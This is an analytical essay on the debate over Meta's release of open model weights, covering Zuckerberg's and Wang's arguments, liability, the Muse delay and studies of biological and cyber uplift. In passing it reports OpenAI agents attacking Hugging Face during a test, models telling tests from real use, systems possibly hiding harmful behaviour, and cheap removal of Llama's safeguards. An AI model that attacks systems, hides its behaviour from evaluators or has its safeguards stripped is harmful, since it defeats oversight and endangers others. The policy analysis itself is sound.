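Andrea Miotti, who directs ControlAI, replied that with catastrophic dangers "offense needs only to get lucky once", while defence has to succeed every time. For example, if a thousand groups each try one attack and defenders have a 99.9 percent chance of stopping each, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Miotti added that a virus can kill in days while a treatment can take years to deploy, a difficulty that LeCun's defensive AI would also face.

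This reply works best for irreversible harms. A bank can survive repeated fraud, so a defender with better computers may well come out ahead against fraudsters. The reply also assumes that the published model improves attackers' odds, and Meta and its critics disagreed about whether Llama did.

Hamza Tariq Chaudhry, a policy specialist at the Future of Life Institute, objected that "not all 'large actors' are benevolent". He said that authoritarian states could use models like Llama to hold on to power, and that AI-powered attacks are much more dangerous for countries with weak institutions and little money.

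Zuckerberg also argued that keeping models closed wouldn't keep them from China, because most technology companies' security is far too weak to stop Chinese spies from stealing the weights. In his view, a world of closed models would leave the best ones with a few big companies and America's adversaries. Miotti said that Zuckerberg's answer to theft was "to just give it to them for free". That doesn't rebut the argument, because if the Chinese government can take the weights anyway, publishing them gives it little that it couldn't already get. However, Zuckerberg's argument covers only thieves with the resources of a state. A small group planning to release a pathogen probably couldn't steal the weights but could certainly download them if they were published.

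But he said on a podcast that year, as Nolan recalled, that it might not be safe to release a model openly after a significant change in capabilities.

### Care in 2025 and balance of power in 2026

In *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter of 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had begun to see glimpses of its AI systems improving themselves, slowly but undeniably. He said superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns", so Meta would have to be rigorous about reducing the risks and careful about what it released openly. He didn't say what the concerns were, and went on to write that a free society has to empower people as much as possible. He still saw wide access as the remedy, with an exception for models he didn't describe. But he accepted that publishing a model could itself be dangerous, the closest he came to the critics' view of open weights.

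His fullest statement is Meta's 10 August 2026 essay, *The Future is for Everyone*. He found it "surprising" that so many people developing AI talked of doom, but he also listed bioterrorism and humanity failing to keep control of superintelligence among the risks. He argued that because people want different things, no single superintelligence could be good to all of them, however well designed. He concluded that power should be spread out. If everyone had a superintelligent agent, he argued, the agents and their owners would check each other, as competing interests do in a democracy or a market.

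Zuckerberg gave the example of a superintelligent lawyer. If only one person had one, that person would win in court even when in the wrong, but if everybody did, he thought, justice would be fairer than it is today, when money often decides the quality of a defence. The example is persuasive because a court already has a judge, rules and an opponent who gets a turn to speak, whereas the victims of an engineered pandemic would have no chance to respond before it started. Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, complained in Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* that Zuckerberg never explained how his scheme would handle "a harm we can't iterate our way out of".

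Zuckerberg asked for humility about biological risk because history offers few precedents. He observed that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely used them, perhaps because doing so isn't profitable. He wanted governments to control dangerous materials and approve treatments faster, both of which would help regardless of what Meta releases. If harmful examples began to emerge, he said, society should adjust its strategy. This resembles LeCun's faith in correcting machines as problems appear, and Bengio's worry about having too little time to react applies here too. The good record of past decades is also weaker evidence than it looks, because very few people had the necessary skill and the worry is that AI will supply it.

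The essay also redefines alignment, which usually means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Zuckerberg wants agents to share the goals of whoever is using them, within legal and safety limits. He fairly objects to the alternative, citing a leading model that refused to help write a letter to prospective parents at a school on the grounds that standardized testing was unethical. But he also argues that billions of people will adopt agents only if they trust them, so adoption by billions would mean the industry had solved alignment.

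That doesn't follow. Wide use shows that people find a product useful and haven't been put off using it. Billions of people use Facebook and Instagram, yet Newton pointed out that Meta is now officially a public nuisance in New Mexico because of the dangers its platforms pose to children. Today's users also can't tell how an agent would behave if it could overrule them, because none of them has been in that position.

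Recursive self-improvement is the hardest case for his theory, as he recognized. He wrote that any lab that doesn't put a substantial amount of computing power into it will "inherently fall behind". A self-improving system might find a way to get 100 times as much intelligence out of the same electricity. A lab with 1 percent of the world's computers would then have the equivalent of 100 units of computing, against 99 for the rest of the world combined.

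Zuckerberg proposes that Meta, the other leading labs and the cloud companies build enough computing capacity to stay competitive in self-improvement, while committing "the significant majority" of it to goals that people set. But this only determines what share of the machines serves those goals, and the danger he described comes from some machines being more capable than others. The plan works only if the hundredfold gain spreads quickly to the computers that serve the public, and a lab that wanted to dominate would keep the gain to itself.

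He wrote that all labs should watch the objectives of a self-improving system and "coordinate and adjust appropriately" at any sign of harmful behaviour. His critics want labs to coordinate before any sign appears, partly because a capable system might hide it.

Zuckerberg wrote as though the choice was between one centralized superintelligence and billions of personal ones. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wanted neither. According to Fortune (2026), he called Meta's path "one of human replacement and disempowerment" and asked governments to arrange a pause, after which AI tools that people can control would be developed. Differences in values don't count against this proposal, because people who disagree about standardized testing, for example, can still agree that they don't want to lose control of their future.

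Zuckerberg's best argument against the critics was that the most dangerous course is for labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were indeed running inside OpenAI. He also noted that companies handling such incidents had relied on open models to patch their systems. Newton thought that labs unable to contain their agents even in tests should be more cautious, and that it made no sense to speed the agents up and give them to everyone at once. The two views are compatible, because an unreleased model can be dangerous and releasing it doesn't make it easier to contain.

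### Whether customers and courts reward safety

In September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to "pace the frontier", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed parts of his proposal. Zuckerberg answered in a post on X on 15 September, which Mathur (2026), in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, quoted at length. His argument has roughly these steps:

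1. People won't want to use agents that don't do what they ask.
2. A lab that neglects alignment will therefore lose customers to labs that don't.
3. A lab whose models cause harm will also face liability for it.
4. Every lab thus has an incentive to go no faster than it safely can.
5. Any lab can slow down on its own, as Meta did with its Muse model.
6. The industry therefore doesn't need an agreement to slow down.

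Someone who holds this position accepts the danger but rejects collective restraint. They don't have to believe the August theory about balance of power, and they could oppose open weights altogether.

The claim about customers is partly right. Hindustan Times' *Zuckerberg rejects calls to slow AI boom*, using text from AFP, says labs have "a strong natural incentive to make their models more aligned". An agent that reliably stops when its owner tells it to is both safer and more pleasant to use, so the market pays for some of the research that Meta's critics want.

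An agent can also hurt people who aren't its customers. If a fraudster asks an agent to write convincing messages to pensioners and it does exactly what he asks, it is perfectly aligned by the standard of user choice. The pensioners can't take their business elsewhere because they were never customers. Zuckerberg's August essay allows for legal and safety limits on what agents do for people. Those limits stop some customers from getting what they want, so they have to come from something other than those customers' demand.

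User choice also gives a weak signal about rare disasters. If two companies sell equally helpful agents, but one has cut corners in a way that creates a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year, a customer would notice no difference in 99 years out of 100, except perhaps that the careless company was cheaper. Car buyers can consult accident statistics because bad cars crash often and one at a time, but there are no statistics on a catastrophe that has never happened, and people can't protect themselves by switching to a competitor afterwards. Some dangerous models don't yet have customers who could reject them. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

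Liability is a better answer because it can make a company pay for harm to strangers. Wang made this argument too, saying in Asianet Newsable's *META's Zuckerberg, Wang Push Back On Calls To Slow AI Progress* that labs have to operate within the institutions of democratic countries and so "face significant liability if their models cause harm". Hugging Face could sue OpenAI, and the pensioners could in principle sue whoever built the fraudster's agent.

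The threat of liability weakens as the harm grows, because a company can't pay more than it has. If an attack killed a hundred thousand people and courts awarded $10 million for each death, the bill would be $1 trillion. Any damages beyond the company's total worth cost its owners nothing extra. Economists call a defendant that can't pay in full "judgment-proof". After an existential catastrophe, there might be no courts. Victims would also have to prove which model had helped the attacker, which is hard when somebody has downloaded the weights, altered them and run them in private.

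Meta's own legal troubles support both sides. Newton reported that four American states are seeking $1.4 trillion in penalties over the company's failures to protect children, a sum large enough to get any chief executive's attention. But the threat came more than a decade after Meta bought Instagram, when billions of people were already using its apps. Courts act after the harm, often long after, so a large penalty may deter the next company without helping the people already hurt.

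According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), Zuckerberg wrote in September that every lab has the "responsibility and incentive" to move at the pace that safe training requires. Each lab can set its own pace in the sense that nobody forces a company to release a model. But in August he had called even a two-month lead "incredibly valuable" and said that labs which hold back from self-improvement fall behind. If he was right then, a lab that slows down alone loses significant ground to rivals that carry on. This is the usual reason for wanting an agreement, and he doesn't address it in the September post.

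At least one senior person at Meta seems to disagree with him. Dawn Song, its vice president of AI research, signed a statement in July with more than 1,100 other employees of leading AI companies. They asked the US government to create a framework for slowing AI development, Newton reported.

### The Muse delay

Zuckerberg cited Meta's own delay of Muse as evidence that a lab can slow down alone. He said Meta had held it back "for several months to focus on safety and security", without asking other labs to wait. He said Meta did this as part of its day-to-day work because it was clearly right for people and for the company. If his account is accurate, it is a real point in his favour, since several months is a long time in an industry where he thinks two months matter.

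Outsiders had little chance to check the claim that safety work delayed the launch. They could see when Meta released its models, but not when it had planned to release them or why it waited. "Muse" is also the name of a family of models, so the name alone doesn't identify a particular one. Press reports of the post don't give a planned date or list the flaws Meta fixed. Poor model performance, a shortage of computers or an unfinished app could also have delayed the launch, and a company would have good reason to mention only the safety work.

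Meta could easily settle some of this by publishing the original schedule with test results from before and after the delay, or by letting an outside evaluator who saw both versions describe what changed. Zuckerberg called using independent evaluators "industry best practice" and wanted more of them, and he said Meta's AI unit already used them in several areas. Altman went further in one respect by promising evaluators "employee-like access", a phrase Giella quoted.

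The delay also seems to conflict with the August essay, in which Zuckerberg said that any policy that slowed American releases "even by a month" could add significant risk to American leadership. He allowed that extra time for safety might be worthwhile if America's lead grew beyond a few months. The delay and the essay are compatible, because he was objecting to national rules, and Meta could wait without holding up other American labs. But the Muse delay is then weak evidence of what a company in first place would do, because such a company would have much more to lose by waiting.

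Zuckerberg also promised that Meta would commit "the significant majority" of its computing power to serving people rather than "racing towards recursive self-improvement". He did not give a percentage or name an auditor. Meta's data centres are so large that even a tenth of their computing power could support a very large research programme.

Zuckerberg's August essay describes a more formal check. He wrote that no one, including himself, should be the sole decision-maker on superintelligence, and that Meta's independent directors would gain the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each release meets them. This is a stronger commitment than a promise to be careful because the directors could refuse, although Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace them.

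### Wang in September and November

In September, Wang set out his own views, which Business Today grouped under alignment, governance, liability and recursive self-improvement. On the first three, he was close to Zuckerberg. He said that customers will move to "more aligned options", that labs need external evaluators and independent oversight of the criteria for launching models, and that the law will punish harm. He was more direct about recursive self-improvement, calling a race toward it "one of the riskiest pathways for potential loss of control to powerful models". He said each lab should stay out of the race, and that Meta was doing so. At that point, like Zuckerberg, he acknowledged the danger but saw no need for a joint slowdown.

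On 29 September Meta and other leading AI companies signed an accord at the White House that provides for internal and external reviews of the technology. The accord is voluntary, as NDTV's *Meta AI Chief Alexandr Wang Warns Of 'Superintelligence'* (2026) noted, so signing it didn't oblige Meta to slow down.

Wang's warning of 22 November began with the claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Raj's *Superintelligence is arriving* (2026) traced his reasoning to December 2024, when an OpenAI model called o3 began to solve the hardest problems in the AIME, an American mathematics contest for high-school students. Wang thought those problems took more raw intellect than most engineers or businesspeople need at work, so intelligence no longer held the models back. In his view, they lacked specialist knowledge, context and the practical ability to get things done, and they gained much of that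 over the next two years. He considered the Riemann Hypothesis possibly the hardest problem people have ever devised. According to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), Wang, who grew up in Los Alamos, where American physicists designed the atomic bomb, added that many physicists would call the bomb "a homework problem" by comparison.

He thought AI research was much less demanding than solving the Riemann Hypothesis, so models would automate it and become "clearly superhuman at improving themselves". They would also speed up work in biology, weapons and economics, possibly too fast for people to understand or monitor. He found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained" self-improvement, or over a machine a thousand times smarter than people in every field.

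The step from mathematics to AI research is the weakest in the argument. A mathematician can check a proof without building anything, and computers can do some of the checking, so a model can try many ideas cheaply. AI research needs experiments that run on expensive machines for days or months. Wang listed experimentation among the remaining gaps, and it could be a large one. His example would also fail if mathematicians found an error in the proof, but that would not explain the progress since 2024.

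If Wang is right to doubt that anyone could control a sufficiently superior machine, Zuckerberg's remedy of giving everybody a superintelligent agent may not protect people, because it works only if the agents stay under their control. Wang also attacked the "lazy thinking" of people who treat superintelligence as inevitable and ask only how to build it safely. Zuckerberg had written in a July Wall Street Journal article, covered by the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026), that the defining question "isn't whether superintelligence will exist" but who will have access to it. That position fits Wang's description of lazy thinking, though he didn't name Meta, his employer, as an example.

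Wang's proposals were much vaguer than his fears. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* reports him saying that society shouldn't accept a "handover" to AI, and that a good future was possible but would probably require the whole industry to depart from its "default path". This moved him away from the September view that each lab could look after itself. News reports of the post mention no law, treaty or limit on capabilities among his suggestions. Free Press Journal noted that he didn't say whether Meta's own approach was part of the default path.

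Wang came closer to answering that the next day, in a reply to Jon Favreau, a podcaster and former speechwriter for Barack Obama. Favreau had called on elected officials to do everything possible to stop the leading labs from handing humanity over to superintelligent machines. Wang replied that leaders of other labs had already said much of what he said, and that his own point was that "this path is not inevitable". He said he was proud of what he and Zuckerberg had done for safety at Meta, citing the Muse delay, the White House accord and Zuckerberg's call for labs to devote most of their computing power to people.

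Meta had announced all of this before his warning, so his defence offered no new restraint. When Favreau asked for action by elected officials, Wang answered that "leaders and leadership matter more than ever". Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, drew the opposite lesson from Wang's post, saying that Congress should urgently pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams.

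## The case against releasing Llama's weights

Meta's critics asked the company for many things, but their most specific demand was that it stop publishing the weights of its best models. Holly Elmore's 2023 protest in San Francisco was about this. The argument behind the demand has four premises:

1. Anyone who downloads a model can remove the safeguards that its developer built in.
2. The developer can't recall a model once other people have copies.
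3. If Meta keeps releasing better models, one of them will eventually be able to help somebody cause a catastrophe.
4. The danger added by releasing that model would outweigh the benefits.

The critics conclude that Meta should stop releasing weights before it gets to that model.

People can oppose Meta's policy of releasing weights while thinking that every Llama model so far has been harmless. In *Llama Llama-3-405B?*, Zvi Mowshowitz was more than 99 percent sure that Llama 3.1 was safe enough. He was fine with its release and expected the direct effects to be good. But Zuckerberg's accompanying letter dismayed him, because he read it as a pledge to keep releasing stronger models until somebody stopped Meta. His objection stands even if nobody has caused a catastrophe with Llama. Nor does evidence that future models will be dangerous show that Meta should have kept Llama 2 private.

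The argument also assumes that Meta would fail to notice the danger in time or would ignore it. A company with reliable tests could release harmless models and hold back a dangerous one. Zuckerberg left this option open in 2024, when he said that it might not be safe to release a model after a significant change in capabilities. A large part of the dispute is therefore about whether Meta's tests would detect a dangerous model before its release.

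A harmless model can also help people build a harmful one. Mowshowitz expected developers to use Llama 3.1 mostly for training other models, and he worried that this would help America's rivals catch up.

### Removing safeguards and recalling copies

Developers train a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests by adjusting the model's weights, and anyone who has the weights can adjust them again. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) reported in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* that people had posted an "uncensored" version of one of the smaller Llama 2 models within two days of Llama 2's release. The researchers put the cost of altering the largest version at $200, compared with $3 million to $6 million for training it from scratch. A year later Jeffrey Ladish, who directs Palisade Research, said his group could strip the safeguards from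 a version of Llama 3 in minutes for 50 cents.

Closed models have weak safeguards too. Users regularly trick them into answering forbidden questions, and some companies let customers do limited retraining. But Transformer's *Meta’s AI ‘safeguards’ are an elaborate fiction* points out that a company running a model on its own servers can block a trick once it learns of it, and can ban the customer. Meta can do neither when someone runs Llama on their own computer.

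Almost nobody disputes that releasing a model's weights is irreversible. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, who are broadly sympathetic to open weights, wrote in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that a developer can stop distributing a model but can't revoke the copies that people already have. *Beyond the binary*, a report by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, says that open-weight models have "no undo button".

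A developer who is unsure about a model has a reason to wait, because six months of further testing delays the benefits by only six months, while a mistaken release lasts as long as anyone keeps a copy. People also find ways to get more out of an old model, such as by connecting it to better tools, so a model that was harmless at release could later become more useful to an attacker. Mowshowitz wanted Meta to test for this.

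Irreversibility is a weaker argument for never releasing a model than for delaying its release. As months pass, testers learn more about the model and stronger models make it less important. Whatever its reasons, Meta kept Muse Spark private for six months before releasing the weights of a later version, and a cautious developer might choose a similar delay for safety.

### Why terms of use are no substitute

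Meta's licence for Llama forbids various illegal and harmful uses. In November 2024, after Reuters reported that the Chinese military had used Llama to develop AI tools, Meta's public policy director, Molly Montgomery, said that any such use was unauthorized and contrary to the company's policy. Transformer called the reply meaningless because Meta could not prevent the use it forbade.

Llama's licence depends on the threat of a lawsuit, and to sue, Meta has to discover the violation, identify the user and bring them before a court that can make them pay. The licence also barred the largest technology companies from using the model without Meta's permission. Meta can enforce that condition because such a company can't hide a product with hundreds of millions of users. But Meta can't see someone planning an attack with a copy of Llama on their own computer, and the threat of a lawsuit is unlikely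 to deter a person willing to commit mass murder. Nor can Meta enforce the licence against the Chinese military, which won't appear in a Californian court.

Transformer asked Meta how and how often it enforced the terms, got no answer, and found no public case of enforcement. Criminals had meanwhile been using the models. Researchers at Indiana University found many hacking tools for sale on the dark web that ran on altered versions of Llama 2, and the security company CrowdStrike suspected that someone had used Llama 2 in an attack on a North American financial firm. These are ordinary crimes and provide little evidence about catastrophic risk, but they show that the terms did little to deter people who meant harm.

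Meta also offers Llama Guard, a separate program that screens the model's inputs and outputs. In Meta's own tests, it reduced rule-breaking answers by an average of 65 percent, though it also made the model refuse more harmless requests. It's useful to a company that wants to control what its customer-service chatbot says, but an attacker wouldn't install it.

### The Llama 2 hackathon

The best-known experiment on Llama's dangers is a 2023 hackathon run by Gopal and colleagues, a group around the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt. They recruited 17 people from the Boston area, from biology novices to graduate students in synthetic biology. Each had one to three hours to find out how a terrorist might obtain the virus behind the 1918 influenza pandemic. Participants used two versions of the largest Llama 2 model side by side, one with Meta's safeguards and one without, nicknamed "Spicy". The organizers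 chose the 1918 virus partly because most people today have some immunity to it, so it would probably fail to spread.

The organizers told participants to make their pretended intentions as obvious as possible. They wanted to know what would happen to a future model with near-perfect safeguards, but Llama 2's safeguards were far from perfect. Requests so blatant that even Llama 2 would refuse them could stand in for any dangerous request to a better-protected model.

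Eleven participants followed this instruction closely. The safeguarded model almost always refused their requests, while Spicy nearly always tried to help. Nobody got enough information to obtain the virus, though one person came very close, and several learned that someone with suitable laboratory skills could obtain it. Where participants had missed key information, the researchers queried Spicy themselves and found that it could supply the answer when asked the right question.

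A novice doesn't know the right question to ask. Gopal and colleagues said that Spicy could walk someone through the easiest route in half an hour if the person could recognize and ignore its mistakes. They also said that information it made up had wasted a lot of the participants' time.

A bigger problem was that no group tried the task with only a search engine. The researchers acknowledged that published sources contained enough to map out several routes to the virus, so people without Llama might have done just as well. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed the experiment along with six other studies of misuse and found no evidence in it that open models add to the danger. They said this didn't make the study wrong, but that the study wasn't enough on its own to show an increased risk.

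The hackathon was better suited to showing what safeguards do, because it compared a model that had them with one that didn't. The difference was large, which supports the claim that removing safeguards from a released model gives users help they would otherwise be refused. But the comparison can't show whether that help is better than what users could find with a Google search.

Gopal and colleagues replied that they had never claimed the information was unobtainable elsewhere. People often ask chatbots about things they could look up, because asking is easier, and someone who learns in an afternoon that a plan is feasible may be more inclined to try it. They also wrote that releasing existing models arguably did not yet do more harm than good, but that releasing future models would. Results from 17 people using Llama 2 could neither confirm nor refute that forecast.

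Some AI safety researchers proposed a law under which a developer that releases weights would have to pay for any resulting catastrophe, whoever caused it, and carry insurance for that liability. An insurer would want to know what the model could do, so it would pay for good tests, and a harmless model would cost little to insure. Insurance would also help cover damages that exceed what the company is worth.

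Both the organizers and their reviewers had some stake in the debate. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, paid for the hackathon. Kapoor's co-authors included Joelle Pineau, then the head of Meta's FAIR lab, and Dawn Song, who has since joined the company.

### Studies with a comparison group

RAND, an American research institute, soon ran the missing comparison by randomly assigning 15 teams to plan a biological attack with either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that the viability of the plans didn't differ significantly between the two groups, with a p-value of 0.64. If the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 64 percent of the time.

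OpenAI found no significant effect for GPT-4 either. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of this research, found that every study comparing models to internet access had reported no significant increase in risk. These results are evidence against the idea that Llama 2 was dangerous. But 15 teams are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and RAND tested models from the summer of 2023.

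*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet when solving biology problems at a computer. In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site tested practical skill with 153 novices in a real laboratory. The group with AI models was no more likely to complete the full set of tasks than the group with only the internet. It did slightly better on most of the individual tasks, but chance could explain the difference.

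By 2025, language models gave novices a lot of help with written biology tasks but little, if any, with laboratory work. An attacker needs to be able to do both, so the fourfold gain does not necessarily mean a fourfold increase in the risk of an attack. The laboratory result is also out of date, since the participants used models from mid-2025.

### Meta's tests of Llama 3.1

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta tested Llama 3.1 before releasing it. To test whether the model helped people hack, Meta recruited 62 volunteers inside the company, half of them experts. Each volunteer attempted a simulated attack with only the internet, then a different one of similar difficulty with the 405-billion-parameter model as well. The model didn't significantly help either the experts or the novices. Practice should have made the second attack easier and exaggerated the model's benefit,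 so the lack of a significant benefit is more convincing. It would be less convincing if the second attack was a little harder than the first.

Meta also let two Llama 3 models attack a deliberately vulnerable computer without human help. In 43 runs, they never broke in. In a third test, on phishing, a Llama model tried to trick another Llama model in conversation while a third judged the attempts. The smaller model did better than the larger one. Mowshowitz found this strange and suspected the smaller model did better because it was also the judge.

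The test for chemical and biological weapons resembled RAND's. Teams of two had six hours to write a plan for a fictitious attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had Llama with web search, a library of scientific papers and tools for running code. Specialists scored each plan on criteria such as scientific accuracy and chance of success. They found no significant benefit from Llama, and Meta concluded that releasing it carried a low risk of contributing to such attacks.

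*Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1* (2024), by the Center for AI Policy, a Washington group, credited Meta for testing voluntarily but objected that, as far as the group could tell, Meta had tested only the version with safeguards. An attacker would use a version without them. The group called this "a closed-source safety test on an open-source AI system" and compared it to hitting a ball off a stand and then bragging about your baseball skills. Mowshowitz raised the same objection and added that testers should also try to strengthen the model with tools and further training, as its users would.

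*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes the tools that the planning teams had but doesn't mention removing any safeguards. If the safeguards were on, the result could mean either that Llama had no useful information to give or that it refused to give it. Meta could have shown which was true by reporting how often the model refused, or by repeating the test with a copy that had its safeguards removed, which Ladish's figures suggest would have been cheap to make.

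Meta's conclusion about Llama 3.1 was probably still right. OpenAI had given the biology experts in its own study a version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse, and found no significant effect. Llama 3.1 was not much more capable than GPT-4. Mowshowitz relied on general knowledge of models in that class, and said he had learned little from Meta's tests.

The objection is stronger against the policy than against that release. A test that can't detect a dangerous model will pass the first one, and Meta would get no warning. Testing is also getting harder. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that the most advanced models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so their behaviour in a test may not be typical even after the testers have removed the safeguards.

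OpenAI showed in 2025 that a company can run the kind of test the critics had asked for. It delayed gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since 2019, and trained copies of it to carry out malicious tasks to see how much harm they could do. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, recounts that OpenAI found gpt-oss no more dangerous than other available models and released it. The paper still criticizes OpenAI for setting its own standard and deciding without outside supervision.

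Two years after Llama failed in all 43 of its attempted break-ins, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Those agents ran on closed models, but CFG cites a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that open models trail the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months. If that still holds, an open model will become about as good at hacking as those agents sometime between December 2026 and May 2028. The attack was not catastrophic, but it makes the premise that some open model will be dangerous look much less speculative than it did in 2023.

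### Marginal risk

Defenders of open weights reply that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what existing tools and other models already make possible. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 would-be attackers succeed with a search engine, 14 with a closed model that they trick into helping, and 15 with an open model. The open model adds five successes compared with the search engine, but only one compared with the closed model. People who disagree about open weights may accept all three numbers but use different baselines.

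Kapoor and colleagues turned this into a procedure. An analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, then works out how much risk and defence already exist without open models. After that, the analyst looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily new defences could deal with it, and states the remaining uncertainties. Six of the seven studies they reviewed had gaps.

The procedure doesn't always favour release. Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people, because open image models had made them easy for non-experts to produce and there was no good defence. They found a low marginal risk from software that searches automatically for security flaws, because hackers had long had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. That finding assumed better models wouldn't drastically change the balance between attack and defence,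 which was a safer assumption in early 2024 than it is now.

Comparing each release with what is already available can also hide a large cumulative increase in risk. If ten successive open models each let one more attacker in 1,000 succeed, the number who succeed would rise from, say, 10 to 20, yet each developer could truthfully report that its own model made almost no difference. This is why Petropoulos and colleagues called OpenAI's comparison for gpt-oss a "moving target". A fixed baseline, such as what people could do with the internet in 2022, would show the whole increase, but it would also attribute the effects of other developers' earlier releases to the latest model.

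Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure doesn't weigh risks against benefits and can't cover dangers nobody has thought of. They also left out scenarios in which AI systems take over, calling them speculative. MIRI and many other critics fear those scenarios most, so a low marginal risk of misuse wouldn't reassure them. A model acting on its own would be much harder to shut down if thousands of strangers had copies.

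### Research and dispersed power

Open weights help safety research, which many of Meta's critics do themselves. Researchers with the weights can look inside a model and repeat an experiment years later. Closed models often become unavailable when their developers retire them, and built-in safeguards can make some experiments impossible. The critics' own evidence depended on access to the weights. If Meta had kept them private, Esvelt's group couldn't have compared two versions of Llama 2, and Palisade couldn't have measured the cost of removing safeguards.

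Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that organized a widely signed 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. He nevertheless praised Llama 3.1 in WIRED in July 2024, saying that the release would let researchers outside the big technology companies do much-needed safety research and that Meta had generally done a good job of testing its models before release. Andrew Critch, who also worries about extinction, had been eagerly awaiting the model. According to Mowshowitz, Critch praised the release but warned that the day was approaching when publishing a frontier model would be irresponsible.

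Hendrycks's praise shows that someone can worry about extinction without opposing Llama. But praising Llama doesn't mean endorsing the release of every later model, and the argument that releasing weights helps research gets weaker as models become more dangerous. Researchers can learn a lot from a model somewhat behind the frontier, and a developer could give them supervised access to a stronger model's weights without releasing those weights to everybody.

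Open weights also spread power, as Zuckerberg has argued and Kapoor and colleagues have argued in more detail. The developer of a closed model alone decides what it will do for millions of people, while users of an open one can change its behaviour. If everyone relied on a single model, its flaws would also be everywhere, much as two security flaws in widely used processors once put a large share of the world's computers at risk.

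Releasing weights spreads power, which is a serious consideration for anyone who worries about a company or government using AI to entrench itself. Still, Meta kept a good deal of power. Only a handful of companies can afford to train such models, and open weights do not reduce the concentration of chips and data centres. When Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model, Llama's users could keep the versions they had but had no say in whether Meta would release another. Open weights also give power to criminals. Geoffrey Hinton told WIRED that if AI software is freely available, "cyber criminals everywhere will be delighted", a remark quoted in Columbia Journalism Review's *Meta wants an open AI world. Is that a good idea?*.

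The US government weighed these arguments in 2024 and decided against restrictions. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had told the Commerce Department to report on the risks and benefits of open weights. The department's telecommunications agency published the report on 30 July 2024, a week after Llama 3.1 came out. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to collect evidence, watch for signs of danger and be ready to act.

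That was a clear defeat for anyone who wanted the Llama weights kept private in 2024. It was much less of a defeat for Mowshowitz or Critch, who agreed with the agency that existing models were acceptable and later ones might not be. They disagreed with it mainly about how much warning the world would get.

### Chinese open models

When Meta released Llama 3.1, Mowshowitz thought it was clearly the best open model. If Meta had kept it private, people who wanted an open model that good would have had to wait. By August 2026, they had plenty of alternatives. Chinese models such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen were closing the gap with the American frontier and reportedly cost much less, according to The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026).

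Chinese open-weight models greatly reduce the marginal risk of any Meta model that is no better than they are, because an attacker who can't download Meta's model will download Qwen instead. But safeguards can still be removed and copies still can't be recalled, and having more developers who might release a dangerous model makes it more likely that one of them will. Petropoulos and colleagues noted that within weeks of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability without presenting comparable safety tests.

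Chinese models also reduce the benefits of a Meta release, a point its defenders make less often. A safety researcher who wants to look inside a model can use Qwen instead, and so can a small company that doesn't want to depend on OpenAI. If Meta counts the Chinese models when it estimates the harm of a release, it should also count them when it estimates the benefits. The remaining benefit is mostly having a good American model. Zuckerberg appealed to this in August when he complained that American developers face restrictions on training data that foreign ones don't.

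Critics can no longer expect restraint by Meta alone to achieve much. If five companies can each release a dangerous model, each can correctly say that holding back alone would achieve little, even though all five could prevent the danger by holding back together. Industry-wide rules would address this problem. Petropoulos and colleagues want stricter conditions for more capable models and suggest that some weights might eventually go only to verified users with an approved purpose. To work, such rules would have to cover Chinese developers, so they are much harder to get than a policy change at one company.

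### Muse Glimmer

Muse Glimmer is a good example of a model with little marginal risk. It scored 35 on an index of general ability in Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026), a big improvement on the 14 scored by Llama 4 Maverick, from Meta's previous open release. But Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B, an open model of about the same size, scored 38, so Glimmer added little to what was already available.

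A general index doesn't measure skill at hacking or biology, so Glimmer could be better than Qwen at one of these while being worse overall. Meta built Glimmer for agents and coding, which are closer to hacking than most of what a chatbot does. Meta also made Glimmer easy to run by compressing it from more than 55 gigabytes of memory to under 20. Few people could run the largest Llama 3.1 model without renting computers from a company that might notice what they were doing. But Qwen3.6 27B is just as small as Glimmer, so Glimmer adds little here too.

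Glimmer's licence, Apache 2.0, has no list of forbidden uses, so its users, unlike Llama's, don't have to promise not to build weapons. Meta could do little to enforce that promise, so dropping it probably didn't reduce safety.

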